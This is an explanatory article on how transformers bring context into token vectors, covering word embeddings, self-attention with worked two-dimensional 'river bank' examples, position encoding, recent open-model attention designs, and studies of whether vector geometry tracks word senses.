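# How transformers use context, and whether they model it in a high-dimensional semantic space

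## What is being claimed, and where does the idea of a semantic space come from?

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and most large language models, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it. A transformer converts each piece of a text into a list of numbers, revises those lists based on the surrounding text, and predicts what comes next. People often summarise this by saying that the model represents context in a high-dimensional semantic space. *Meaning becomes geometry*, a web page for the general public by the German research centre ScaDS.AI, describes words as points or vectors in a multidimensional space.

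Most of the ideas in that summary are older than the transformer. In the 1950s, psychologists and people working on document search were already giving words positions in a space, and by 2013 a small program could learn useful positions from raw text. The newer idea is to use context, so that a word's position changes with the sentence around it.

### Tokens, vectors and angles

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "cat" is usually one token. A rarer one like "scrummed" might be split into "scr" and "ummed", depending on how the developers built the model's vocabulary. For most purposes, you can think of tokens as words.

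A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Suppose someone rates objects on two scales that run from −5 to 5, one from small to large and the other from rough to polished. A limousine might get (4, 3), a piano (3, 4) and a beach pebble (−4, 3). Each pair is a vector with two dimensions, one for each number, and can be drawn on graph paper as a point, or as an arrow from the centre to that point. A third scale, say from cold to hot, would add a third dimension. The vectors inside a transformer have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

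Two pieces of that arithmetic come up constantly. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. For the limousine and the piano it is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, and for the limousine and the pebble it is 4 × (−4) + 3 × 3 = −7. A dot product is large when two arrows point the same way, but it also grows when the arrows get longer. The cosine removes the effect of length:

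cosine of *a* and *b* = (dot product of *a* and *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

All three arrows here have length 5, so the cosine is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 for the limousine and the piano, −0.28 for the limousine and the pebble, and 0 for the piano and the pebble. A cosine of 1 means two arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

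Researchers who work with word vectors usually measure similarity with the cosine, which gives a precise number even for two words that have no meaningful relation. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, a paper about the pitfalls of geometric models of meaning, uses the example of "dodecahedron" and "chilly", and says that in such cases "no answer should be given, rather than a precise float".

A language model stores one vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It looks up this vector before taking any context into account. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contrasts embeddings with bare symbols, which can only be the same or different, whereas vectors can be more or less alike. An older Hinton talk, which Robert Wright quotes in Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI’s Emerging Power*,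 gives the example of a translation system whose vector for "Tuesday" ends up very close to the one for "Wednesday" and very far from the one for "although".

These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the weights. The training task is next-token prediction. Given "The horses need their oats and", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.6 to "hay", 0.1 to "water" and tiny amounts to thousands of others. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Backpropagation finds those directions for all the weights at once. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explained to Mounk that text suits this kind of learning unusually well. For image recognition, people had to label millions of pictures by hand, but in a document the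 next word is itself the label, so there are trillions of examples.

### From rating scales to word2vec

*Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* credits H.P. Luhn with what is probably the first vector account of meaning. In 1953, he described a concept as a field in a multi-dimensional array, where topics that shared identifying terms would lie near each other. Developers of search systems adopted the idea and kept using it, but computational linguists mostly preferred symbols and rules for several more decades.

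The psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues built semantic spaces by hand, most notably in a 1957 book. They proposed a small number of basic dimensions, such as small to large and rough to polished, and asked volunteers to score words or things on them. The limousine and the pebble are a small example of this method. Every number is easy to interpret, but somebody has to choose the scales in advance, and the scores can't capture a difference in meaning that falls outside them.

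In the 1990s researchers began to derive the dimensions from data. Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues published in 1990, takes a table of how often each word occurs in each document of a collection and compresses it so that each word has only about a hundred numbers. Kevin Lund and Curt Burgess (1996) counted which words appeared near which others. Hinrich Schütze, who worked on a similar "Word Space", wrote in 1993 that in it "semantically related words are close, unrelated words are distant". These methods didn't use volunteers' ratings, and the dimensions no longer had names. A dimension might matter a great deal to a word's position without matching any property that a person would think to list.

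All these methods assume that words occurring in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. This is the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J.R. Firth in the 1950s. "Horse" and "donkey" both turn up near "hay", "cart" and "stable", so their rows of counts look alike, and a program with only a few examples of "donkey" can use its data on "horse". *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod 2024), a philosopher's account of what the transformer suggests about word meaning, points out that the hypothesis's advocates treat it as provisional and judge it by its results.

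One known weakness of this approach is that it tends to place "hot" and "cold" close together, although they are opposites, because they occur in much the same sentences. The results also depend on what the researcher counts as a word's surroundings, which can be anything from the two adjacent words to a whole document. So similar vectors primarily indicate similar patterns of use, and how far that coincides with similar meaning has to be checked case by case.

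Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, replaced counting with prediction. In Grindrod's description, a small neural network takes a sentence with one or more words masked out and predicts the missing words. Backpropagation then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over a very large body of text. Each word has its own set of weights between the network's input and its middle layer, and after training those weights serve as the word's vector. Similar words should end up with similar vectors. If "tea" and "coffee" occur in nearly the same sentences, the network has to make nearly the same predictions from both, and the easiest way to do that is to give them nearly the same vectors.

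Grindrod writes that the vectors impressed researchers by improving the best results on a broad range of other language tasks to do with meaning. The masked-word game itself was of little interest. Grindrod calls the improvement "a partial vindication of the distributional semantic approach", which seems about right, because it showed that the vectors carry information about meaning that other programs can use, but not how much of meaning they carry or in what form.

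### One vector for every "bank"

A serious limit of word2vec is that it gives each word a single vector. It uses the same list of numbers for "bank" in "She moored the boat at the bank" and "She paid the cheque in at the bank". Because training drew on every use of the word, that list is a kind of compromise between the river and money senses, weighted by how often each occurred in the text. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* warns more generally that averaging observations loses information about them, and that the midpoint between several different things need not represent anything sensible.

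Words that aren't plainly ambiguous also cause trouble, because what they convey can depend on context. Grindrod borrows an example from philosophers of language, "The Netherlands is flat", which is true when comparing countries but false if the standard is a snooker table, though the dictionary sense of "flat" has hardly changed. Words like "this" and "I" depend entirely on the occasion. Adding word vectors together also loses word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same total, with no record of who bit whom.

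To handle any of this, a program has to change a word's vector according to the words around it. Before the transformer, recurrent neural networks did this by carrying a running summary from each word to the next, but long texts were slow to process and links between distant words tended to fade. The transformer's attention mechanism computes a new vector for each token as a weighted mixture of information from other positions in the text, however far away they are. Grindrod notes that this procedure still needs something to start from. A transformer first looks up one fixed embedding per token, much like word2vec's. It therefore still starts from the older kind of semantic space, where "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about boats or cheques.

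### Hinton's deformable blocks

The best-known popular picture of this process is Hinton's. In a talk on 7 April 2025, reported in Perimeter Institute's *Perimeter symposium AI sparks big questions and big ideas*, Hinton asked the audience to start from a Lego model of a car, then imagine that the blocks are words in about a thousand dimensions, each with many hands. The blocks connect by shaking hands, and each one changes shape depending on how it connects with the others. Two months earlier, in a keynote titled "What Is Understanding?", Hinton had described words as "flexible Lego blocks" that adapt to their surroundings, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*.

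Hinton's example at the Perimeter Institute was the sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan". A scrum can be a disorderly struggle, but hardly anyone has seen "scrummed" used for something one person does to another. Most people still understand it at once, because the rest of the sentence leaves only a few meanings the word could have. Hinton then added, "That is what it is to understand the meaning of a sentence."

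The picture rests on a view of word meaning that Hinton has held since the 1980s. The abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes two theories that seem to conflict. In the first, a word's meaning is a set of features. Buntz (2024), *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, a report of another Hinton keynote, gives the example of "lion" and "tiger", which share the features of being large, carnivorous and feline. In the second, a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words. Hinton proposed that a network can learn features for each word that serve only to predict other words, which makes both theories true of the network.

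Hinton tried this out in 1985 on a small network, with about 1,000 weights and about 100 training examples. The examples were three-word facts about family trees (a person, a relationship, a second person), and the network had to predict the third word from the first two. It learned six numbers for each person. Hinton found that these numbers tracked things like nationality, generation and branch of the family, which nobody had programmed in. The network could then complete facts that were missing from its training data because it had learned, for instance, that an uncle belongs to the generation above. Word2vec used the same basic idea almost thirty years later, but Hinton's example was small enough for a person to check every number. Hinton regards today's language models as descendants of this network, with far more layers in which the features can interact.

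Hinton then makes a much stronger claim, that large language models understand. They turn words into features, the features interact, and the results predict the features of the next word. Buntz quotes him as saying "that is understanding". Hinton argued to Mounk that good prediction requires understanding. A table of common phrases is enough to guess "chips" after "fish and", he said, but a system that has not understood a question will be bad at predicting the first word of the answer. Many linguists and philosophers reject the claim that the models understand, including some who accept everything Hinton says about the mechanism.

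### Four claims in one

The Lego picture, like the phrase "modelling context in a high-dimensional semantic space", runs together four claims:

1. A token's vector depends on its context.
2. The geometry of the vectors follows meaning.
3. The model computes with that geometry.
4. All this amounts to meaning, or to understanding.

These claims require different tests, and an earlier one can be true even if a later one is false. For example, a transformer with random, untrained weights would still give "bank" different vectors in different sentences, though nothing in it would represent meaning.

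A transformer's design shows that its vector for a word depends on context, and running the model confirms it. Anyone with the model's weights can feed it the boat sentence and the cheque sentence, stop it at any layer and subtract one "bank" vector from the other. The useful questions are which other words caused the change, by what steps, and how large it was.

To show that the geometry follows meaning, a researcher needs a measure of meaning that does not come from the vectors, such as people's ratings of how similar two words are or the separate senses listed in a dictionary. Distances or directions in the space then have to match that measure, and match it better than they match properties such as spelling, word frequency or part of speech. It also matters which part of the geometry is tested. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* holds that only the close neighbourhoods in such a space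 are meaningful, and that there is little reason to read meaning into its overall layout. If that is also true of transformers, finding "Tuesday" beside "Wednesday" is weak evidence for a larger map of concepts.

A pattern can be present in the vectors and play no part in what the program does, so whether the model computes with the geometry is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse, as an example Hinton gave on On the Media shows. Someone asked ChatGPT to describe the loss of a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, and it wrote that socks have inalienable rights from their manufacturer. Hinton explained that it "has sensible vectors that represent socks and manufacturers and God and creation". The joke is evidence that the program can carry an analogy through, but not about which internal quantities produced it. To find that out, researchers need interventions,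 in which they change a vector while the model is running and see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if they push the vector for "bank" from its river position towards its money position, words like "loan" should become more probable as continuations.

The claim about understanding differs from the others because people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about it. Wright, in Nonzero, credits language models with the functional equivalent of understanding a sentence and stays agnostic about whether they experience anything. Hinton, in a remark reported by Buntz, takes the interaction of features to be understanding. Judging the claim therefore also requires an argument about what meaning is. On one view, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, so the question is whether the model has captured those relations. Another view is that "cat" gets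 its meaning from some connection with cats, which raises the question of how a system trained only on text could have one.

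## How does self-attention mix context into a token's vector?

Self-attention gives "bank" different vectors in the boat sentence and the cheque sentence. At each position, it adds information from the vectors at earlier positions, in amounts that depend on what those vectors contain. The rest of a standard transformer processes each position separately, so "boat" can affect "bank" only through attention.

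### From translation to self-attention

Attention started as a fix for translation programs. Neural translators in 2014 typically used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and another to write the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, since a long sentence had to fit into as many numbers as a short one. Their system kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it gave every source word a weight and used the weighted sum of their vectors. On English-to-French translation, this raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8, and the gain was clearest on long sentences.

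"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" gives an example of why graded weights work better than matching words one to one. The French for "the" can be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the noun that follows. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the paper's system has to use both English words to choose the article, and its weights did cover both.

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept the weighted sum but dropped the recurrent networks. In their transformer, each position in a text draws information from positions in the same text, which is why the method is called "self-attention". Self-attention links any two words in one step and can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network has to process them in order. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight processors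 and beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 BLEU points. The model had one half for reading the source text and another for writing the translation. Today's leading models mostly keep only the writing half, called the decoder, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of language models.

### One attention head, step by step

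An attention head works on the residual stream, the running vector at each position. This vector, written x_i for position i, starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads it and adds to it.

The head multiplies x_i by three matrices (grids of numbers set by training) to produce a query vector (q_i), a key vector (k_i) and a value vector (v_i). Roughly, the query represents what information is relevant to this position, the key represents what other positions' queries can match, and the value represents the information this position passes to them. These roles follow from where each vector appears in the calculation, and nobody assigns them during training.

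The head scores how relevant position j is to position i by taking the dot product of q_i and k_j and dividing it by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 entries. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance 64, so scores of 8 or −8 are ordinary. Without this scaling, the next step would turn a gap of 8 between two scores into a ratio of about 3,000 to 1 between two weights. Nearly all the weight would then fall on a single position, and small adjustments to the matrices would barely change the output, making it hard for training to improve them. Dividing by √64 = 8 shrinks the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this explanation was right, but they also had a practical reason to scale the scores, because earlier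 work had found that unscaled dot products did worse than another scoring method when the vectors were long.

The head then applies a mask, which replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. Without the mask, the vector at "their" in "The horses need their oats" could contain information from "oats", the token the model has to predict there.

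The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total, so the weights all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly 0. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products, passes the sum through an output matrix, and adds the result to x_i.

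For all positions at once, the calculation up to the weighted sum is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d_k + M) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. Kᵀ is K turned on its side, so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. M is the mask, with 0 for each position a token may read and minus infinity for each later one. The softmax works on each row separately. If W_O is the output matrix and a_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the update at position i is:

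new x_i = x_i + (a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_ii v_i) W_O

Real models also rescale vectors to a standard size at various points, which these formulas leave out.

In a decoder, the mask lets a word's vector adjust only to earlier words, so the popular picture of words adjusting to one another isn't literally accurate. In Hinton's sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan", the frying pan comes after "scrummed", so the vector at "scrummed" doesn't change in response to it in any layer. The model has to combine the two at the positions from "frying" onwards, which can attend to "scrummed".

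### "River bank" in two dimensions

Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions, one for water and one for finance. Let "the" be (0, 0), "river" (2, 0) and "bank" (1, 1), so that "bank" starts exactly halfway between its two senses. Let all four matrices be identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so that every token's query, key and value are simply its vector. In the phrase "the river bank", the head at "bank" then computes the following:

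| Token | Vector | Dot product with (1, 1) | Divided by √2 | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| river | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.45 |
| bank | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.45 |

The weighted sum is 0.45 × (2, 0) + 0.45 × (1, 1), or about (1.34, 0.45) with unrounded weights. Adding it to the old vector moves "bank" from (1, 1) to about (2.34, 1.45), which is on the water side.

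Only part of that change comes from the context. "Bank" also attends to itself, which adds (0.45, 0.45) and makes the arrow longer without turning it. "River" adds (0.89, 0), which turns the arrow from 45 degrees above the water axis to about 32.

If the phrase is "the money bank" and "money" is (0, 2), the weights are the same and "bank" moves to about (1.45, 2.34). The cosine between the two copies of "bank" has dropped from 1 to 0.89. A trained model can widen the difference over many layers.

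I named the axes for convenience. A real model's dimensions have no labels, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether any direction represents water. I also chose the numbers to make the arithmetic work, so the example shows how attention *can* separate two senses of a word, but it isn't evidence that trained models do it this way.

### Where to read and what to copy

In an attention head, the query and key matrices affect only the attention weights, so they determine which tokens the head reads from. The value and output matrices determine what it copies from those tokens. Zhang and colleagues merge each pair into a single matrix, following a 2021 analysis by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Researchers often call the two pairs the query-key circuit and the value-output circuit.

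The river example shows that the value matrix can change independently of the query and key matrices. If only the value matrix changes, so that it swaps the two axes, "bank" still gives "river" a weight of 0.45. But it now copies (0, 2) from "river" and ends up at (1.45, 2.34), on the finance side, so the same weights have the opposite effect. A chart of attention weights, the most common way to illustrate what a transformer is doing, therefore shows which tokens a head attended to but not how they changed the vector.

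Identity matrices also hide how flexibly queries can be matched with keys. With them, a token attends most to tokens whose vectors resemble its own, and the score for "bank" attending to "river" is the same as the score for "river" attending to "bank" would be if the mask allowed it. Trained matrices have neither restriction. For instance, a verb's query can match the keys of nouns without those nouns' queries matching the verb's key.

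### Why there are many heads

A single head produces one set of weights per position. Suppose the model needs information about both who is acting and where, and the head splits its weight evenly between "sailor" and "harbour". The head then outputs the average of their two value vectors, and later layers may be unable to separate what came from each word. Two heads can attend to the two words separately and write the results into different directions of the residual stream.

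Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. Their vectors had 512 entries, but each head's queries, keys and values had only 64, so the eight heads together took about as much computation as one full-sized head. They described joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Zhang and colleagues write the same calculation as multiplying each head's output by its own smaller matrix and adding the results.

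Current models are much larger. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its announcement (2026). Its model card lists 93 layers, 96 attention heads and vectors of 7,168 entries. Different heads come to do different things during training, though nobody assigns these roles.

### How word order gets in

So far, only the mask in the calculation depends on word order. If you change the phrase to "river the bank", the vector at "bank" is still (2.34, 1.45), because a sum is the same in any order.

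Vaswani and colleagues encoded word order by adding a second vector to each token's embedding, computed from the token's position. Its entries follow sine and cosine waves, the shortest repeating about every 6 tokens and the longest about every 63,000. The researchers hoped the waves would help the model handle texts longer than any in its training data. Position vectors learned during training gave nearly identical results.

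Most modern models use rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It leaves the embedding unchanged and rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position. Shifting both tokens by the same number of positions rotates the query and key by the same extra angle, which keeps their dot product the same. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

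If the query for "bank" is (1, 1) and the key for "river" is (2, 0), their score is 2 before the model accounts for position. Suppose it does so by turning each vector 10 degrees per position. With "river" one token back, the score falls to 1.62, whether the words are at positions 2 and 3 or at 102 and 103. With "river" four tokens back, it falls to 0.25. But distance can also raise a score. For "money", whose key is (0, 2), the score rises from 2.32 at one token back to 2.82 at four. Training can therefore produce heads that favour a particular distance as well as heads that favour nearby words. A real head divides its queries and keys into many pairs of numbers and turns each pair at a different speed, so some pairs are sensitive to small distances and others to large ones.

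Rotation normally applies to queries and keys but not to values, so position affects which tokens a head attends to but not the information it copies from them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes an exception. These models save memory by using one vector as both key and value, so the copied information is rotated too. They then rotate the head's output back by an angle that matches the reading token's position, so the only positional information left is the distance between the reading token and each token it copies from.

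A model can also do without any position encoding, because the mask supplies some information about order. In "dog bites man", the vector at "bites" can take in information from "dog" but not from "man". In "man bites dog" the reverse is true, so a second layer that reads the vector at "bites" receives different information. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that removing rotary encoding from the full-attention layers made little difference in the main phase of training. After later training, however, the model without rotary encoding failed to stop generating text much more often, so the developers kept the encoding. By contrast, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses no position encoding in its full-attention layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

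### Why long texts are expensive

Each attention head compares each token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, producing one score per pair. A text of n tokens therefore needs n(n + 1) ÷ 2 scores per head. That is about 500,000 scores for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million, roughly a hundred times as many, for 10,000.

The amount of computation self-attention needs was rarely a problem in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that self-attention needs less computation than a recurrent layer when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, which was true of most sentences in translation. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens, far more than the 7,168 entries in each of its vectors.

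Self-attention also requires memory. Because of the mask, an earlier token's key and value never change as the text grows, so a model generating text can store them in a key-value cache and compute only the newest token's. In one common setup, which *DeepSeek-V4* uses as a baseline, each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 entries of two bytes. Each layer therefore needs about 4 kilobytes per token, or about 4 gigabytes for a million tokens.

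### What open models use in 2026

The developers of the leading open models have responded in several ways, often within the same model. The mildest is to share keys and values between heads. In grouped-query attention, which the baseline above already uses, each head has its own queries, but several heads use the same keys and values. Latent attention, which *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) traces to DeepSeek-V2, stores keys and values in a smaller compressed form. DeepSeek-V4 goes further and uses a single vector for all the heads of a layer. Sharing alone shrinks the cache, but the model still compares every query with every earlier position.

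Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small component called an indexer averages the keys in each short block of tokens and scores the blocks. The main attention heads attend only to the tokens in the highest-scoring blocks, plus the most recent few. The Qwen Team first trained the indexer to reproduce the weights of full attention, then trained the whole model to work with the indexer's selections. At a million tokens, the attention calculation ran 7.6 times faster when processing input and 4.9 times faster when generating text. The indexer still scores every earlier block for every token, so its computation still grows with the square of the length, though more slowly.

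DeepSeek-V4 combines selection with compression. Some of its layers merge each small group of tokens into one entry and select the most relevant entries. Others merge much larger groups and read all the entries. Both kinds also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek-AI reports that with a million tokens of context, the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with 40 layers. Two of them read only nearby tokens, and the rest use compressed sparse attention. In designs like these, "bank" can draw on a "river" far back in the text only through an entry that blends "river" with its neighbours. In the layers that select entries, the indexer must also pick that entry.

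The most radical change replaces the cache with a memory of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses in three of every four layers, keeps a single matrix per head. At each token, it fades the matrix slightly, looks up what the matrix currently returns for the new key, and writes in a correction towards the new value:

new memory = α × old memory + β × key × (value − what the faded memory returns for that key)

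Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory the model keeps, and β sets how strongly it writes to memory. The model computes both from the current token. The amount of computation per token stays constant however long the text gets.

Suppose that, in the river example, the keys and queries are scaled to length 1, nothing fades, and "river" is written at full strength and "bank" at half strength. Reading the memory at "bank" then gives (1.21, 0.50), close to the attention head's (1.34, 0.45), so "bank" again moves towards water. But writing "bank" disturbs the record of "river", so looking up the key for "river" now returns (1.85, 0.35) rather than (2, 0). After thousands of tokens, such interference can make it impossible to recover a particular word exactly. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention refines the fading by giving each dimension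 of the key its own rate, so that one part of the memory can fade quickly while another lasts.

These layers are worse at exact recall, so developers usually mix them with ordinary or sparse attention. The Qwen Team compared two transformers, each with 28 layers and 25 billion parameters. One used full attention in every layer, while the other used it in only every fourth layer and Gated DeltaNet in the rest. The mixed model did better on eight of nine benchmarks and averaged 53.8%, compared with 49.9% for the full-attention model. The team cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component caused each gain. Still, the results suggest that a model can use context well without full attention in every layer.

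*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs published up to September 2026, including hybrids that mix different kinds of attention or memory. It classes none of the 6 entries from 2022 and 2023 as hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. No single design has become standard, and K2-Horizon, one of the eleven high-performing open models the survey compares, still uses full grouped-query attention in every layer. All eleven keep some way of looking up earlier tokens directly, but in Kimi K3 only 24 of the 93 layers do so, and the other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention. The softmax formula therefore describes about a quarter of the layers that bring context into a token's vector in that model.

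## How do the layers turn that vector into a prediction of the next token?

In the river example, the attention head leaves the vector at "bank" at (2.34, 1.45), on the water side. Later layers add to this vector, and after the last layer the model compares the result with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token's stored vector matches the result, the more probable that token becomes.

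### From vector to probabilities

Each block of a standard transformer has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on one position at a time. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. In the simplest version, each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed set of weights, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the resulting value, to the stream.

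Suppose a neuron has the weights (1, −1) and adds multiples of (1, 0). After "river", its dot product with the vector at "bank" is 2.34 − 1.45 = 0.89, so it adds (0.89, 0) and moves "bank" to (3.23, 1.45). In "the money bank", the dot product is −0.89. The neuron replaces negative results with zero, so it adds nothing here and responds only to water. Without this cut-off, it would subtract (0.89, 0) from the vector at "bank" in "the money bank".

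The model normalises the vector before each layer processes it, and once more at the end. The usual method divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies each one by a factor learned during training. The division removes the effect of the vector's length, so a final vector twice as long gives the same prediction.

The unembedding then scores every token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's own vector. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "flooded" with the vector (1, 0) and "lent" with (0, 1). The softmax, the same function that produces attention weights, turns the two scores into probabilities:

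| Stage | Vector at "bank" | Score for "flooded" | Score for "lent" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 50:50 |
| After attention | (2.34, 1.45) | 2.34 | 1.45 | 71:29 |
| After the neuron | (3.23, 1.45) | 3.23 | 1.45 | 86:14 |

In "the money bank", the attention step gives 29:71 instead. The table leaves out normalisation, which would shrink (2.34, 1.45) to (1.20, 0.74) and change the odds to 61:39 before any learned factors are applied. A real model does the same for a vocabulary that typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). The program running the model picks one token, usually at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

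### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The first two rows of the table apply the unembedding to vectors that the model hasn't finished with. Researchers do the same with real models, using a method called the logit lens ("logit" is the name for a token's score before the softmax). A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. For the vector x at layer *l*, it computes:

scores = unembedding × normalised x

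The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an article about methods for reading a model's internal vectors, applies the lens to an open 34-layer Gemma 3 model from Google, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lowest layers shown, starting at layer 15, the top tokens are generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

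"Spider" would be a strange next word here, so the lens seems to show an intermediate step toward "eight". But the words "spins webs" would activate "spider" in any model with good word associations, so only an intervention can show whether the model uses it to reach the number.

The lens often produces nonsense in early layers because it assumes that information is already stored in the directions the unembedding uses. Later layers move information between directions as well as adding to it. Suppose the vectors in the river example had a third dimension, and the attention head recorded "river" there, giving (1, 1, 0.89). If neither word's unembedding vector uses that dimension, the lens still shows 50:50. A later neuron could use the third number to add to the first, and the odds would suddenly shift, even though the information was already there. Some newer methods therefore translate an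 early vector into the final layer's terms before applying the unembedding. The tuned lens trains a separate translator for each layer, while the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of the later layers.

### Does a word's position follow its sense?

If context moves a word's vector according to the word's meaning, the vectors for "bank" should form one cluster for rivers and another for money. Coenen, Reif and colleagues looked for such clusters in BERT in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). BERT is an early Google transformer with no mask, so each word's vector can also depend on the words after it. For any word a user typed in, their tool fetched 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it and plotted the word's vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" formed three well-separated clusters for three meanings, and within one of them the sentences were roughly ordered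 by how many people died.

Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the researchers also ran a numerical test. They averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word in hand-labelled text, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, compared with 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense. The geometry therefore carries information about senses, but guessing already scores well because most words have one dominant sense.

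In a further experiment, the team used "and" to join 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". In the final layer, the share of words whose vectors were nearer the wrong sense's average rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining on a random sentence had no such effect. So the other sense of the word moved the word's vector towards that sense, even though a human reader would keep the two apart.

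Newer models also separate the senses of a word. *Perturbation* (2026) tested five language models on 20 ambiguous words, with 100 sentences per word divided equally among its senses. The sentences grouped by sense both in the models' vectors and in a second measure based on how the models learn.

Dividing the examples equally among senses makes the task easier than it is in ordinary text. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) kept the natural frequencies, including the many words that occur in only one sense, and tested various methods for sorting each word's occurrences into senses without labels. No method beat simply putting all of a word's occurrences in one group. So the easily visible clusters for "die" don't mean that a program can find every word's senses from the vectors alone. Adding information from Wiktionary, which lists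 senses, improved the results.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured how far apart an ambiguous word's vectors in two sentences were across the layers of three decoders, the largest with 64 layers. They tested each model on about 160 sentence pairs for words with unrelated meanings and about 90 for words with related meanings, such as "mouse". In the largest model, the typical cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two vectors rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. The predictions, read with the logit lens, kept diverging through to the end.

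This can happen because the cosine depends on everything in a vector, including parts that don't affect the prediction. The two copies of "bank" in the river and money examples have a cosine distance of 0.11. If both vectors also had a 10 in a third dimension that the unembedding doesn't use, the distance would fall below 0.01, while the scores for "flooded" and "lent" would stay the same. Search tools that compare late-layer vectors by cosine can therefore miss differences that still affect the model's predictions.

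Some of the measured distance probably comes from the different surroundings, since the paired sentences also differ in most of their other words. As a control, the researchers compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" and found much smaller distances, but those two sentences contain the same words. A fairer control would use one sense of a word in two unrelated sentences. Another problem is that one of the study's examples is "The bank of the river was muddy", where "river" comes too late to affect the vector at "bank" in a decoder.

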